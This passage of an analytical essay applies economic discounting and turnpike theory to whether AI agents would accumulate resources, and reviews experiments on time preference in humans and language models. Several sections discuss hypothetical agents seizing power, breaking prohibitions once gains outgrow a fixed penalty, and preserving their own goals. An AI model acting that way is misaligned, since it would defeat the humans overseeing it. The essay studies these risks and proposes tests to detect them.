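The best argument for letting wealth stand in for other goals comes from economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. In 1958 they considered a planner who wants an economy to reach a particular mix of goods. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) quotes their comparison with a car journey. On a long trip, it pays to take the turnpike (a toll motorway), "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end", though minor roads may be better for a short one. The economy's turnpike is the mix of goods that grows fastest when the planner reinvests everything.

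For example, an agent might want to own as many telescopes as possible at the end of its plan. It already has some, and renting them out lets it increase their number by 3% a year. Factories would grow at 5% a year, but the agent loses 10% of its holdings when it swaps telescopes for factories and another 10% when it swaps back. Switching to factories and back multiplies its telescopes by 0.81e^(0.05T) over T years, compared with e^(0.03T) if it keeps the telescopes, so switching is better if the plan lasts more than about 10.5 years. Over a century, the agent ends up with about 120 times as many telescopes as it started with if it switches, and about 20 times as many if it doesn't.

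An agent that wanted chess computers and faced the same costs would also hold factories for nearly the whole century. Both agents would discount a gift of factories in the same way, because a factory that arrives D years earlier grows into e^(0.05D) factories. We can infer that over a long plan, δ(D) = e^(−rD) applies to many agents that don't care about wealth itself, with r set by the fastest-growing mix. The argument supports only this exponential function, because the hyperbola and the hybrid require an adaptive time frame, and here everything counts towards the same final date.

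Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* proves a version of the theorem for a closed economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all the inputs doubles all the outputs. Under certain conditions, every best path stays close to the fastest-growing one in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't increase with the length of the plan.

The theorem assumes the planner cares only about the final stock of goods. An agent that wants to play good chess every day has a reason to spend resources along the way, so it faces the saving problem instead. Constant returns also fail if the agent runs short of something it can't make, such as land.

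One recent forecast applies the turnpike theorem to the US economy after robots and AI have replaced all human workers. It divides the economy into 71 sectors, keeps consumption at today's level and assumes no new technology. If machinery runs day and night, the fastest-growing mix of goods grows at a continuous rate of 71% a year, doubling in just under a year. But today's economy makes too little machinery and metal to grow that fast at first, so energy output takes 2.4 years to double, then 1.4 years to double again and 1.1 years to double a third time. An agent planning only two years ahead would hardly reach the fastest-growing mix.

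If the forecast's assumptions hold, it is evidence about how quickly an economy could reach its fastest-growing mix. It does not separately test whether planners with different goals would choose that mix, because the calculation requires the economy to end with it.

### Goals that need only so much

Suppose an agent has holdings of 1, growing at 5% a year, and needs 10 to achieve its goal. It reaches 10 after ln 10/0.05, or about 46 years, and gains nothing from growth beyond that.

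Until then, the growth-derived function works well. A gift of 0.1 at the start brings the goal forward by 1.9 years, and the same gift in year 40 brings it forward by 0.27 years. The ratio is 0.14, close to e^(−0.05 × 40). A gift in year 47 is worthless, although the function still gives it a positive weight.

Having a target also changes how the agent treats risk. A growth maximiser declines the seizure of computers that has an even chance of multiplying its holdings by 10. An agent that has 1 and needs 10 by tomorrow should attempt it, because otherwise it will certainly fail. Once it has 10, it should refuse even a coin toss that would either triple its holdings or cut them by a fifth, although a growth maximiser would accept that bet.

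The agent may want more than 10 as a precaution. Doubling its holdings to 20 would take another 14 years. Suppose this would cut the risk of failure from 1% to 0.5%, but the agent would have to put off its goal until then. Even with a discount factor of 0.999 per year, it should not wait, because the delay would reduce the goal's value by 1.4%. But if the reserve can grow in the background while the agent works on its task, the agent has no reason to stop adding to it. A modest goal therefore limits accumulation only if accumulating has some downside for the agent.

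### Goals of keeping something as it is

Trélat and Zuazua prove a turnpike theorem in which the turnpike involves no growth at all. The agent pays a cost at every moment that depends on how far the system is from a target and how hard the agent is working to control it. In the linear case with squared costs, the best plan stays near the steady state with the lowest running cost. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance from that state is at most proportional to

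e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t)),

where ν depends on the system but not on the length of the plan. If ν is 0.5 per year, each term takes about 9 years to fall to 1%. The phases at the two ends therefore take up 18 years of a century-long plan, but nearly all of a 20-year one.

Suppose an agent controls a building's temperature and gives equal weight to the squared error, in degrees, and the squared rate of heating, in degrees per hour. If it has plenty of time, the error after t hours is proportional to e^(−t), so a building that starts 10 degrees too cold is within 0.1 degrees of the target after 4.6 hours. The agent's long-run plan is then to do almost nothing except keep the temperature there. Long plans tend to converge, but whether they converge on growth depends on the goal.

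Maintenance may still require wealth. If maintenance costs 1 a year and the agent's holdings earn 5%, it needs 20 to pay for maintenance forever. With only 15, it would run out of money after 28 years, so it has a strong reason to acquire another 5 and no reason to acquire more than that.

### Goals with a date

A deadline fits the analogy if the agent wants as much as possible on a given day, as with the telescopes. Even then, any payment or investment income that arrives after the deadline is worth nothing. Suppose a machine costs 100 and yields 15 a year, which the agent can reinvest at 5%. With unlimited time, the income is worth 300. With T years left, it is worth 300(1 − e^(−0.05T)), so the agent should buy the machine only if more than about 8 years remain.

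Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. A growth maximiser would treat the delivery as a small payment and might well put it off for a better one.

### Goals that forbid certain acts

Some prohibitions only slow the agent's growth. If the fastest way to grow earns 8% a year but involves theft, and the best honest way earns 5%, an agent that won't steal multiplies its wealth by 148 in a century instead of 2,981. Its discount function for a ten-year delay rises from 0.45 to 0.61. The honest agent looks more patient only because it can earn less on an early payment.

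A prohibition works differently if the agent treats breaking it as a loss to weigh against gains. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that value some goals so highly that achievable progress could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Growth in an agent's holdings can also make the gains outweigh the loss over time. Suppose the forbidden act would add 10% to the agent's holdings, and the agent counts it as a loss of 100. With holdings of 10, the gain is only 1. At 5% growth, the gain passes 100 after 92 years, and the agent breaks the rule.

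As an agent grows richer, a 10% gain eventually outweighs any fixed penalty if the agent values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last. If it instead values the natural logarithm of its wealth, a 10% gain is always worth about 0.095, so any fixed penalty larger than that deters it permanently. An absolute prohibition also holds however rich the agent becomes.

Thorstad doubts that training would produce agents prone to such swamping. He argues that no known case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent carries the wrong goal from training into new situations, comes close to what a catastrophe would require. He also reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do over decades of growth, especially if the penalty it assigns to harm stays fixed while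 the gains increase.

An agent might also dislike power-seeking itself. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could override any benefit, so we can't be certain that an agent with unknown goals would choose more power. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, and he thinks such agents might still choose power more often than not.

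### Growth that is not exponential

A quantity may not compound at a steady rate, even if having more of it always helps. With a fixed time frame, the discount function for a small payment is δ = F(x₁)/F(x₂), where F(x) is the speed at which holdings of size x grow, and x₁ and x₂ are the holdings at the two dates.

| How holdings grow | Holdings at the two dates | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 40 and 80 | 1 |
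| Exponentially | 40 and 80 | 0.50 |
| As the cube of time | 40 and 80 | 0.63 |
| Logistically, with a ceiling of 100 | 10 and 50 | 0.36 |
| Logistically, with a ceiling of 100 | 40 and 80 | 1.50 |
| Logistically, with a ceiling of 100 | 50 and 90 | 2.78 |

Cubic growth is what we would expect from an agent that spreads through space in all directions at a constant speed. Its holdings are proportional to t³ and its rate of growth to t², so

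δ(D) = (t/(t + D))²,

where t is the time since it began to expand. This is a power law. For an agent that has been expanding for 100 years, a payment a century later has a weight of 0.25, compared with 0.0067 under exponential growth at 5%. For one that has been expanding for 1,000 years, the weight is 0.83. Adding up the weights, a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 100 to the first agent and 1,000 to the second, so permanent resources become more attractive as the agent gets older. The agent still keeps to its plans, because it gives each calendar date a fixed weight, proportional to 1/t².

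But the formula assumes that a payment moves the agent further along its growth path. If the speed of light limits the expansion, as in Bostrom's example of space probes, extra matter at the centre doesn't make the frontier move faster. The agent can only add the matter to its stock, so δ is 1 if no other investment is available. Cubic growth therefore leads to a power law only if extra resources speed up the expansion, which is the reason for asking about reinvestment.

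Logistic growth might describe a service that spreads by word of mouth until everyone uses it. Suppose it can reach 100 million people and has 50 million users when someone gives it another million. By the time it would otherwise have had 90 million users, it has 90.35 million, so the gift has added only 0.35 million. A gift of a million users at that later date would have added the full million, so it counts for 2.8 times as much as the earlier one. The effect is reversed while the service grows from 10 million to 50 million users, when a later gift counts for less than an earlier one. Between 10 million and 90 million the two effects cancel and δ is exactly 1, so an analyst who measured only the endpoints would miss both.

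### Agents with random desires

An analyst who knows nothing about the goal can't answer any of the five questions. Gallow asks what we can still predict. He gives a superintelligent agent, Sia, a random desire for each way the world could turn out. The expected strength of her desire is the same for every outcome, and learning how much she wants one doesn't help us predict how much she wants the others. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value given these desires.

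Between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act that might lead to many outcomes is an average over many random desires, so it is usually close to the middle and less likely to be the best. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes, and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. If Sia has one act of each kind, their chances of being the best are 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

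The second bias he describes is towards Sia keeping her current desires. Suppose she will later choose between a and b, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only one possible outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

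Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, and she loses nothing by waiting, she waits unless today's prize is the best of the ten. She therefore has a 90% chance of waiting.

Gallow gives several reasons to doubt that this is an argument for gathering resources. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that the objection that a superintelligence could gather resources at little cost assumes something about Sia's desires, since a cost is something an agent doesn't want. New technology and a better mind may also make the future less predictable, which counts against them under the first bias.

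Having more choices differs from having more resources, and even from staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she will probably play. Likewise, getting rid of humans might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on her.

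In an online discussion of a draft, a reader objected that control over the future would be valuable for the vast majority of random desires, so most agents would acquire it early. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what would happen in that case. In another exchange, about a case where the biases pulled in opposite directions, he had "no idea" which would have the larger effect.

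In a simple calculation for one case, unpredictable outcomes make Sia less likely to acquire resources, but she is still more likely than not to do so. Suppose she can settle for one certain outcome or acquire resources and then follow any of nine plans. If each plan also has a certain outcome, she acquires the resources with a probability of 90%. The probability falls to 76% if each plan has four equally likely outcomes of its own, and to 56% if each has a hundred.

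The calculation assumes that resources give Sia more plans and that her desires don't favour early results. In Gallow's model she is as likely to prefer a late outcome as an early one, so an agent that discounts the future doesn't have random desires in his sense. His results are a good reason not to assume that rationality alone leads an agent to acquire resources, but they don't rule out a strong tendency to do so in particular circumstances.

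### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney's point that most agents would find near-absolute power tempting also works as a reply to Gallow. In Tarsney's framework, the value of a position changes smoothly with what the agent can achieve from it, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. Both of Gallow's biases about outcomes then favour power, since it gives the agent more choices and leaves less to chance. Tarsney also argues that money, energy and computing power can expand what an agent can do in every direction, though he admits that treating them as useful for any end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

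How much risk the agent would take still depends on what it wants. Suppose that without power it gets one of ten outcomes at random, and that a failed attempt to gain absolute power leaves it with nothing of value. A "hard to please" agent, in Tarsney's phrase, might value only one of the ten, so it should make the attempt if the chance of success is above 10%. An "easy to please" agent that values nine of them should make the attempt only if the chance is above 90%.

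Near-absolute power is also a target, beyond which more growth adds little. But the target may be so distant that the agent could behave much like a growth maximiser for a long time. An agent that needed a million times its present holdings would have to grow them for 276 years at 5% a year, or for 19 years at the 71% in the automation forecast.

If power depends on the agent's share of all resources, the thing to measure is how much faster it grows than everyone else, not its own growth rate alone. An agent that grows at 5% while everyone else also grows at 5% gets no closer to control. If the others grow at 3%, the agent takes 230 years to go from 1% of the total to half. The agent would gain as much from slowing its rivals' growth by one percentage point as from raising its own by the same amount. A model of the agent's wealth growth alone would leave out this motive to slow rivals.

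## Measuring how real decision makers discount

Growth-derived discounting predicts how an agent should weigh later payments in given circumstances, and experimenters can compare that prediction with what people and AI systems choose.

### From choices to a discount curve

*Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* describes the usual method. An experimenter repeatedly asks someone to choose between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, then estimates a discount rate from the answers. If a person is indifferent between 1,000 now and 1,250 in a year, their discount function at one year is 1,000/1,250, or 0.80.

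An exponential with a rate of 22% a year and a hyperbola, 1/(1 + κt), with κ = 0.25 fit that single answer equally well. The curves separate at longer delays. The exponential discounter would want 2,441 to wait four years, and the hyperbolic one only 2,000.

Experimenters often assume that twice as much money is worth twice as much to the person. If its worth instead rises with the square root of the amount, the discount function at one year is √0.80, or about 0.89, rather than 0.80, and this assumption makes the discounting look almost twice as strong as it is.

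Measured discount rates also depend on how the experimenter arranges the questions. *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2012) compared several designs using real payments and two representative data sets. The most common design produced a hyperbolic pattern, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, but other designs produced a constant or rising rate. The answers also violated transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers a to b and b to c should prefer a to c. A hyperbolic pattern from one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of a stable hyperbolic preference.

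### Telling growth maximisation from a fixed preference

Suppose people play a game in rounds under different circumstances, and an experimenter measures how much they would need to be paid ten rounds later to give up a payment of 100. The table compares a growth maximiser with a person who treats every choice separately and always discounts by 1/(1 + 0.05t), where t is the number of rounds from the decision.

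| How wealth grows | Time frame | Rounds until the 100 | Starting wealth | Growth maximiser wants | Person with the fixed hyperbola wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By fixed amounts | Fixed | 10 | Any | 100 | 133 |
| By 5% a round | Fixed | 10 | Any | 165 | 133 |
| By fixed amounts | Adaptive | 10 | Any | 200 | 133 |
| By fixed amounts | Adaptive | 5 | Any | 300 | 140 |
| By 5% a round | Adaptive | 10 | 10,000 | 331 | 133 |
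| By 5% a round | Adaptive | 10 | 100 | 430 | 133 |

An experimenter who changed only the horizon H would need the size of the effect to tell the two people apart, because both want more to wait when the early payment is closer. For two future payments, the steepness of discounting is 1/(H + 1/κ) under the fixed hyperbola and 1/H under the growth-derived one. Halving the horizon therefore doubles the steepness for the growth maximiser but raises it by only a fifth for the other person in the table.

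Even a perfect match with the growth maximiser's column would not show that someone cares about growth itself, because a player who only wants the most money by the end of a long game should respond to many of the same changes.

Adamou and colleagues call the 1/H steepness a testable prediction, and wrote in 2020 that they planned experiments that could falsify their model. Ordinary questionnaires already raise a difficulty for the model. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) put the human discount rate at about κ = 0.013 per day on the Kirby questionnaire, a standard set of 27 choices between money today and more money some days later. If κ = 1/H, the early payment would have to be about 77 days away to produce that rate, but on the questionnaire it arrives the same day.

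The model doesn't explain a hyperbola even if we assume a fixed time frame because nobody can repeat a questionnaire's offers. With a fixed time frame, it predicts either no discounting or exponential discounting. *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* also compares rates of reward but replaces the horizon. In its formula, the steepness of discounting depends on how far back a person looks when estimating how quickly rewards usually arrive. If other rewards are negligible, a κ of 0.013 corresponds to looking back about 77 days, which is easier to believe.

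Some experiments do make the time frame matter. Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006), in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, gave people a task in which each choice used up time they could have spent on later choices. They concluded that people can discount in the way that suits such a task. Bixter and Luhmann (2013), in *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, also fixed the length of the session, and varied the size of the rewards in one experiment and the pause between choices in another.

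The pause is informative because changing it can change the best choice without changing either offer. Suppose a player can have 10 points after 5 seconds or 15 points after 10 seconds. With a pause of 1 second, the smaller reward gives 1.67 points a second and the larger one 1.36. With a pause of 10 seconds, the rates are 0.67 and 0.75, so the player should switch to the larger reward, whereas someone with a fixed preference would have no reason to switch.

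Animals often fail tests of this kind. Sutlief and colleagues note that hyperbolas fit animals' choices better than exponentials do, as reward-rate theories predict. They also note that in most such tasks the animals earn rewards at far below the best possible rate. A good hyperbolic fit is therefore not enough to show that an animal maximises its reward rate.

### Human choices under two growth laws

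Experimenters have changed the growth law in studies of risk-taking, which test the theory behind growth-derived discounting but not the discounting itself. A growth maximiser should ignore risk when gains and losses add to wealth (η = 0) and maximise expected log wealth when they multiply it (η = 1). Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that multiplicative gambles alone cannot distinguish a growth maximiser from someone with logarithmic utility, because both would make the same choices.

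In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues therefore tested 18 people under both laws. Each person received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) on each of two days. On one day, each of nine images added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other, each of nine different images multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Participants learned the effects by watching, then made 312 choices a day between gambles, each with two images as equally likely outcomes.

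The most likely value of η was about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase was 1.00, as the theory predicts. The choices on the additive day support the theory less strongly than these estimates do. Linear and logarithmic utility favour different gambles in 25 of the 312 choices. Participants followed logarithmic utility in 72% of these on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. A perfect growth maximiser would have followed it in none of them on the additive day.

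Critics objected that participants had to guess their current wealth, and that the two days differed in the limits on wealth and in how much people could expect to have. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues addressed these points in a larger, preregistered study, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (2026). They showed participants their wealth on screen, updated it after each of the 160 choices in each condition, and paid them in proportion to their final total. They analysed results from 58 of the 68 people they recruited.

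The group's η was 0.10 under additive dynamics and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, and all 58 people had a higher η under multiplicative dynamics. People who were more cautious than average in one condition also tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44), so temperament still mattered. This is strong evidence that people can adapt their risk-taking to the growth law within minutes. One of the researchers, Ole Peters, also helped write the discounting model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

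The reason for the adaptation is less clear. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection by Doctor and colleagues, who think that a model of such choices should cover the whole series of gambles and not each one separately. For example, suppose someone with an unchanging logarithmic utility for their final winnings has 1,000 points and expects another 9,000 from later rounds. In the additive game, a coin toss for plus or minus 400 is as bad for them as losing about 8 points for certain, compared with 84 if this were the last round, so they act as if they hardly mind risk. In the multiplicative game, each result multiplies everything that follows, so they stay as cautious as they would be in the last round.

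This person's η would appear to rise from near 0 towards 1, even though their utility function never changed. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that they test only one version of expected utility theory, in which a person applies the same utility function to wealth at every choice. Their results are evidence against that version, but not clearly against the idea that people plan for their final winnings.

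Vanhoyweghen and colleagues gave 81 people 80 choices each, and showed about half of them a running clock. Except in a few easy checks, each choice was between a safer and a riskier gamble with the same expected value. Under multiplicative dynamics, people who saw the clock chose the safer gamble significantly more often than people who didn't. Under additive dynamics, the clock made no difference. The researchers conclude that intuition favours growth. However, they gave prizes only to the six people with the highest totals, which rewards risk-taking. This makes the overall level of caution hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain why the clock mattered only under multiplicative dynamics.

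A discounting version of these experiments would replace the gambles with guaranteed payments at different dates. If people who learned a new growth law in an hour also changed how they discount, as in the table above, that would be much better evidence for growth-derived discounting than any study of risk.

### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put similar questions to language models, asking them to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, they estimated the amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to the results. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lay close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. With increasing model size, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse. The comparison leaves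 out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues infer that the larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how much weight it gives to later payments. A hyperbola with κ = 1 per month gives a payment five years away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential at 5% a year gives it 78%.

The answers also don't match the growth-derived hyperbola. If "now" means within a day, the horizon is so short that a growth maximiser with an adaptive time frame would need about $60,000 to wait two months, twice the largest offer. It would have taken the $1,000 whenever the delay was two months or longer, so there would have been almost no curve to fit.

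Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They scored each model's patience separately from how consistently it chose and how well it solved the same kind of problem when given one clear objective. This matters because a curve fitted to confused answers still produces a discount rate. Most recent models scored well on consistency and ability, and 36 rewordings of the prompt had little effect on their measured patience.

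Smaller models' discounting can be much less regular. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, needed less compensation for longer delays, as if it required an extra 10% to wait one month but only 5% to wait two. Qwen3-8B, which has about twice as many parameters, needed more compensation the longer the delay, as one would expect, though it discounted weakly over short periods.

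Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied a different version of Qwen3-4B. They report discount rates below 0.005 a day for language models on the Kirby questionnaire, a third to an eighth of the human rate. At 0.005, $100 in 90 days is worth $69 now, compared with $46 at the human rate. The measured rate also depends on whether the model reasons step by step, which made the 4B model more biased towards the present but the 8B model more patient.

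They also tested whether models take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years, and some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger one in about half of these cases, mostly because of the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

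The deadline test is more relevant to accumulation than a discount rate. An agent with a one-year task has no use for a data centre that will be ready in ten years, but a model that ignores deadlines might acquire one anyway. A low discount rate measured by a questionnaire wouldn't reveal this mistake.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also tell a short-term preference from a long-term one with 99% accuracy, using the model's internal activity at one layer. Adding a fixed pattern to the activity at an earlier layer raised the odds of a long-term choice about 3.4-fold. This suggests that researchers may eventually be able to measure or adjust a model's time preference directly. The model represents time horizons in detail, but they often don't affect its choices.

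### From answers about money to an agent's goals

A model that answers a question about money may be giving advice that suits the user or playing a role, rather than expressing a goal it would pursue. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how much the role matters in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*. They asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller amounts sooner, and converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. Some prompts told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and others gave it an identity.

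DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted their answers across nearly the full range when told to think about the future or the present. They were also patient when told to play a finance minister or answer as an AI, and impatient when told to imagine a disaster. The other ten models hardly followed the instructions about time, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to focus on the future. For models that follow such instructions, a measured discount rate may depend more on the assigned role than on the model.

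The test also covers only a narrow range of discount factors. Its most patient score, 0.95 over three or four weeks, compounds to between 0.41 and 0.51 over a year. An agent deciding whether to spend ten years acquiring computers would need a far higher factor, which the test could not detect.

Researchers could separate an agent's advice from its own priorities by giving it a budget for its task and letting it choose when to receive more. The agent could then use the payment, and a bad choice would hurt its work on the task. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing models' rankings of outcomes with their answers to open-ended questions. In those answers, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Their rankings therefore predict their other answers fairly well, but those answers had no consequences, so the comparison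 doesn't show whether the rankings also predict actions.

A hyperbolic fit is even weaker evidence of growth maximisation in a language model than in a person. People discount roughly hyperbolically and models learn from what people write, so a model could reproduce the pattern without any preference for wealth. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences grow more similar with size because their training data overlaps. Changing the return the model is told it can earn would be a better test, although a model that had learned how interest works might also respond as a sensible investor would, without maximising growth.

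The discount factor γ used in training can affect what an agent learns to do without becoming part of its goal. Suppose γ is 0.9 per step, and an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 ten steps later. The later reward is discounted to about 0.70, so training reinforces taking the 1, and the agent will probably learn to act impatiently in choices like these.

In other situations, γ may have little influence. Suppose every training task ends after ten steps. An agent that cares only about the next ten steps and an agent that cares equally about all future steps would behave the same way and earn the same rewards, so training could not favour either. On a thousand-step task, the agent that cares about all future steps might spend hundreds of them gathering resources, while the short-sighted agent would not.

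Language models first learn by predicting text, which involves no rewards to discount. In later training with rewards, a step might be a fragment of a word or a whole response, and neither lasts a fixed amount of time, so an analyst can't convert a language model's discount factor, γ, into an annual rate of time preference. Researchers could measure how γ affects an agent's time preference by training copies of the agent with different values of γ, then comparing their choices on tasks much longer than those in training.

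### Observing how an agent gathers resources

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some states as means to an end. They described 20 situations, each with two possible starting points that had different chances of leading to a good or bad outcome. Larger models' valuations of the starting points were more consistent with the likely outcomes. This consistency disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. Larger models therefore seem to value some states instrumentally, at least in their stated preferences.

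The researchers also rated outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models tended to prefer outcomes that gave them more non-coercive power, and this tendency was about as strong in small models as in large ones. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. The models were comparing short descriptions, and choosing power involved no delay, so their preferences don't show how long an agent would put off its task to gain power.

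A long simulation can add that cost, but only if gathering resources isn't itself the task. In Vending-Bench, which Fish and colleagues cite, an AI agent runs a vending machine business and its score depends on its profit, so an agent that accumulates money is doing its task. To detect whether an agent accumulates more than it needs, an experimenter has to know how much the task requires.

Suppose an agent must process 100 files. It has one worker program, which processes one file an hour, and it can add identical workers before it starts, each taking an hour to set up. With n workers in total, the job takes (n − 1) + 100/n hours. This is shortest with 10 workers, which take 9 hours to set up and 10 to process the files. For 400 files, the best number is 20. An agent that used 30 workers for 100 files would take about 32 hours instead of 19, so wanting to finish quickly could not explain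 the extra workers.

The experimenter can also state a time preference. For 100 files, the agent should use about 7 workers if a file loses 5% of its value for each hour before it is finished, and about 4 workers if it loses 20%. A growth maximiser that counted workers as wealth would keep adding them for the whole run, regardless of the number of files or the time preference. Varying both would show whether the agent gathers resources for its task or for some other reason.

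This design needs the setup time. If adding workers did not delay the files, even an agent that only wanted the files finished would have no reason to stop adding workers.
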